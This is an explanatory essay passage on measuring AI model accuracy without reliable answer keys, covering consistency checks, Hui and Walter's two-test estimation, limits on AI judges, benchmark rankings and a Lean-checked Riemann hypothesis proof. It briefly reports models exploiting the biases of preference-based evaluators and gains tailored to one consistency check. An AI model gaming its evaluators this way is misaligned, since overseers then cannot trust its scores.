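A tester can also use contradictions to put an upper limit on a model's accuracy without an answer key. If the tester asks pairs of questions that have the same right answer, and the model contradicts itself on 10% of the pairs, at least one answer in each of those pairs is wrong. At least 5% of all its answers are therefore wrong, and its accuracy is at most 95%.

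Passing consistency checks does not establish a minimum level of ability. Fluri and colleagues write that "finding nothing does not mean an absence of bugs". A program that answered "50%" to every yes-or-no question would never break the rules about opposites, rewording or Bayes' rule, but its forecasts would be useless. A model with a coherent but false picture of the world would also pass.

Training a model to pass a consistency check makes passing weaker evidence of ability if the improvement is specific to that check. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, its answers to the two were inconsistent in 2.9% of cases, down from 10.9%. Its failure rate on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. The samples were small, so the rise may be due to chance, but there was no sign that the improvement extended to reworded questions.

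### Estimating accuracy without a reference

Comparing two sources of answers can sometimes reveal how accurate both are, even if neither is reliable. In *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, Hui and Walter (1980) worked this out for medicine, where doctors often have to assess a new test against an old one that also makes mistakes.

Their method gives both tests to everyone in two groups, where the disease is more common in one group than the other. There are six unknowns: each test's false positive and false negative rates, and the share of each group that has the disease. Within a group, each person tests positive on both tests, on neither, on only the first, or on only the second. The shares of people in these four categories must add up to 100%, so each group supplies three independent numbers. Two groups supply six, which is just enough to solve for the six unknowns.

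Hui and Walter applied this to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. The two groups were 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 people from a study at a Missouri sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease. The last row of the table comes from 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture.

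| | Mantoux | Tine |
|---|---|---|
| False positives (estimated) | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| False negatives (estimated) | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| False negatives (confirmed patients) | 3.0% | 3.3% |

The agreement is impressive for a method that never used a confirmed diagnosis. But the confirmed patients came from the same sanatorium study as the second group, so the agreement is less independent than it looks.

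In AI testing, two AI judges could serve as the two tests, and correctness could take the place of the disease. The two groups could be responses from a strong model and a weak one. If the method worked here, testers could measure the accuracy of the judges and the models together, without an expert who knew the answers.

The method depends on assumptions that are hard to meet. Each judge's error rates must be the same in both groups, but judges may err more on harder or more sophisticated responses, as Omni-Judge seems to have done. The tester must also assume that the judges are better than chance, because the equations always have a second solution in which every judgment is reversed.

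The assumption most likely to fail is that the two tests make independent errors. Among people who have the disease, a miss by one test must not make a miss by the other more likely, and the same must hold for false alarms among healthy people. Hui and Walter thought this reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. The assumption is less obviously true of their own example, in which both tests check for a skin reaction on the arm.

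Similar AI models break the assumption badly because they learn from much of the same text and so pick up the same mistakes. Dorner and colleagues cite research showing that a stronger model tends to be right wherever a weaker one is, and on some other questions too. Most of the stronger model's mistakes are therefore ones the weaker model also makes.

A small calculation shows what this does to the estimates. Suppose two judges each wrongly assess 10% of responses, whether the response is right or wrong. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on 18% of responses. But suppose they are similar models, make the same mistake on 8% of responses, and each make a separate mistake on another 2%. They then disagree on only 4%. A tester who assumes independence looks for the error rate *e* at which

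2*e*(1 − *e*) = 4%,

and gets 2%, a fifth of the true rate. (The other solution is 98%, which is the reversed one.)

Adding a better judge doesn't help if the tester still assumes that all the judges err independently. Suppose a human expert who is wrong on only 5% of responses, independently of the models, joins the two judges. The expert disagrees with each model on 14% of responses, while the models rarely disagree with each other. Solving the equations for all three gives an estimated error rate of 2% for the models and about 12% for the expert. The most accurate judge gets the highest estimate because the method treats the models' agreement as evidence that they are right. Torrance's 1994 thesis, *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, examined how dependent errors distort such estimates in medicine.

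Two judges are easier to make independent when they use different kinds of methods, for example when one reads an argument and the other runs an experiment. Two models from different companies may not differ enough to be independent.

Another option is to make weaker assumptions about a judge and accept a less precise answer. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates a model's accuracy using the rates at which the judge accepts right and wrong responses. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of a model's responses overall and 20% of wrong ones. If it accepts 95% of right ones, the model's true accuracy is (90 − 20)/(95 − 20), or about 93%. If the tester knows only that the judge accepts between 92% and 98% of right responses, the model's accuracy could be anywhere from about 90% to 97%. That range is too wide to separate leading models, and someone still has to justify the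 92% and 98% bounds.

### AI judges can save about half the human work

Researchers usually estimate an AI judge's error rates by having experts label some of the responses it graded. Suppose the judge passes 85% of 10,000 responses. Experts check a random sample of 500 and pass 88% of them, while the judge passed 84% of the same 500. The judge is about four points too harsh, so a better estimate for the full set is 89%. This correction, called prediction-powered inference, removes the judge's bias on average, whatever its cause.

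Dorner and colleagues proved that, at the frontier, a few expert labels and a huge number of AI judgments can't replace a huge number of expert labels. If an AI judge is right about a model's responses no more often than the model itself is right, even the best method of correcting the judge's errors can at most halve the number of expert labels needed. Testers who needed 1,000 labels without the judge will need at least 500 with it, however many AI judgments they collect.

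Suppose a model gives 1,000 responses and 900 are right. A judge with the same 90% accuracy misjudges 100 of the 1,000. At best, it catches all 100 of the model's mistakes and wrongly flags 100 good responses. A flagged response is then as likely to be right as wrong. If the judge also missed some mistakes, its verdicts would be even less useful.

The exact limit depends on the correlation *ρ* between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Expert labels can become more valuable by a factor of at most

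1 / (1 − *ρ*²).

In the favourable case, *ρ*² is 4/9, so the factor is 1.8 and 1,000 labels are as useful as 1,800 would otherwise be. The best possible factor approaches 2 as the model and the judge both approach perfection, but never exceeds 2.

When Dorner and colleagues tested judges on MMLU and a set of chatbot comparisons, the savings were usually smaller. With simple right-or-wrong verdicts, the factor stayed below 2 except when leading models of the time judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge express uncertainty increased the savings a little.

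The limit applies when experts label a random sample. Cleverer sampling might do slightly better, although the gains in experiments were small. The limit is also looser when the judge is better than the model. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could multiply the value of the labels by up to four. Such a judge is realistic when judging is much easier than doing the task, which is why verifiers are so useful. When the two are about equally hard, a new model that is better than all earlier ones has no better model to judge it.

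The same limit applies to human judges, because the proof doesn't depend on the judge being a machine. It also covers a panel of reviewers who are right less often than the model, and as models improve, more human reviewers will be less accurate than the models they judge. The method also needs some correct labels for the AI judge to double, so it can't work if nobody can provide any.

### Rankings survive more than scores do

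Moritz Hardt thinks benchmarks have never been very good at measuring a level of ability. He argues in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) that their main scientific product is rankings. *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), a Quanta Magazine interview about his new book on the subject, presents him as considering benchmarks broken but fixable.

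His best evidence comes from image recognition in the 2010s. Models that did better on ImageNet generally did better on other image collections, although their scores varied a lot between collections. Researchers also built ImageNot, a deliberately different collection, from noisy web data. When they trained the main ImageNet models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order.

*Compass and certificate*, by Koyejo of Stanford, describes a similar experiment. In 2019 Recht and colleagues made a new ImageNet test, following the original procedure. Models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking hardly changed. Koyejo concludes that a benchmark can be a good compass without being a certificate. A compass is enough for a developer who wants to know whether a new version is better than the last, but a regulator deciding whether a system is safe needs the score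 itself to be meaningful, and can't simply release the system to find out.

Errors in a test's answer key do not change the expected ranking of models as long as no model gives the same wrong answers, and correcting Humanity's Last Exam left the order of seven models almost unchanged. A flawed test may therefore rank two systems correctly even when both know more than its authors, as long as both still make mistakes on the sound questions.

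A test can rank models in the wrong order when they share the errors in its answer key, as in the reversed ranking of Dorner and colleagues. This can also happen when the key comes from an AI judge that is only fairly good. A judge that agrees with experts 85% of the time is guaranteed to order two models correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 30 percentage points. For models two points apart, it would have to agree with experts more than 99% of the time.

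Hardt thinks rankings are less stable now than in the ImageNet years. Language models train on huge amounts of web text, so a weaker model may score higher because it has seen more material like the test. He suggests giving every model the same practice material before testing it. When a test combines many tasks into one ranking, adding a weak model to the comparison can change the order of the strongest ones.

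He calls the problem of models that surpass their human evaluators "existential" for benchmarking, and ranking the models doesn't solve it. If the best of ten models is well ahead of the rest, its position doesn't show whether it is slightly better than the test's authors, far better, or still worse.

### One theorem and a general ability

The Riemann hypothesis shows that people can fully certify a result none of them could have produced. The Lean proof that Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 has 17 million lines in 175,187 files, far more than anyone could read.

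A day after its release, the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib certified it as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that they checked four things:

- The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, where specialists in Lean and number theory had examined it.
- The files compile. Dozens of people ran them and got the same result.
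- The theorem at the end of the proof is exactly the one in Mathlib. Two separate programs compared them.
- Every logical step is valid. Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers all accepted the proof.

Two of those checkers have formal proofs that they can't accept a false theorem, provided ordinary set theory is sound. All the checkers ran on an exported copy of the proof, so code hidden in the original files could not have changed the result.

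Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo. One checker went through all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems the results depend on and found no errors. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, also made with Claude, and it passed too.

Mathematicians knew that the hypothesis was true before they could explain why. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, which he wrote with help from three AI systems, was 265 pages long on 22 November and still unfinished. It reduced the central inequality to thirteen simpler statements but had not yet proved any of them in ordinary mathematical language. The sceptic's argument does not apply here, because the check did not depend on anyone knowing the answer.

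But the certificate covers a theorem, not the system that helped find it. Lean would have accepted the same 17 million lines if Alpöge had written them all himself, or if Claude had needed a million attempts.

A success proves that the ability exists in some form, since Alpöge and Claude together did this at least once. Measuring how reliably a system solves hard problems requires a fixed set of problems and a count of the failures, as in FrontierMath Erdős. A single success, even on a problem chosen in advance, is weak evidence about the success rate. A system that solves 5% of such problems would have a 5% chance of solving that one, so the usual 95% lower confidence limit on the success rate is only 5%.

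The problems also have to resemble the work people want the system to do. A perfect score on a large random sample of open problems in number theory would certify remarkable ability in number theory, but not the ability to judge whether a contract is fair or notice that a client has asked for the wrong thing.

### Questions that nothing settles

Judgments like those are hard to test with any of these methods. No program can check whether an answer about a contract is good, and the writer can't build the question backwards from a known answer. The writer can pool specialists' opinions, but the specialists may disagree or share a blind spot. Hui and Walter's equations assume that every patient either has the disease or doesn't, but there may be no such yes-or-no answer to whether a criminal sentence is just or whether an interpretation of a novel is the best one.

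In other cases there is a correct answer, but graders learn it too late or never. A forecast of how a pension reform will affect people who are now 20 can't be marked for decades, and even then nobody will see what would have happened without the reform.

In practice, developers fall back on people's preferences, or on models trained to imitate them. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes this as usual for fully open-ended writing, and warns that as evaluation relies more on such substitutes, their biases and a system's ability to exploit them matter more. As with GDPval, relying on preferences can also lower the score of a model that has noticed something experts generally miss.

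Bail decisions are hard to grade because people disagree about what a fair decision is, and because when a suspect stays in jail, nobody learns whether releasing them would have led to another crime. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects, along with altered versions that were clearly better or worse. In 78 cases the model refused bail on the real record but granted it on a worse one, such as a record with an additional crime. In each of those cases, at least one of the two decisions must be wrong. They found no such contradiction in the other 1,482 cases, but that doesn't mean the model decided those well.
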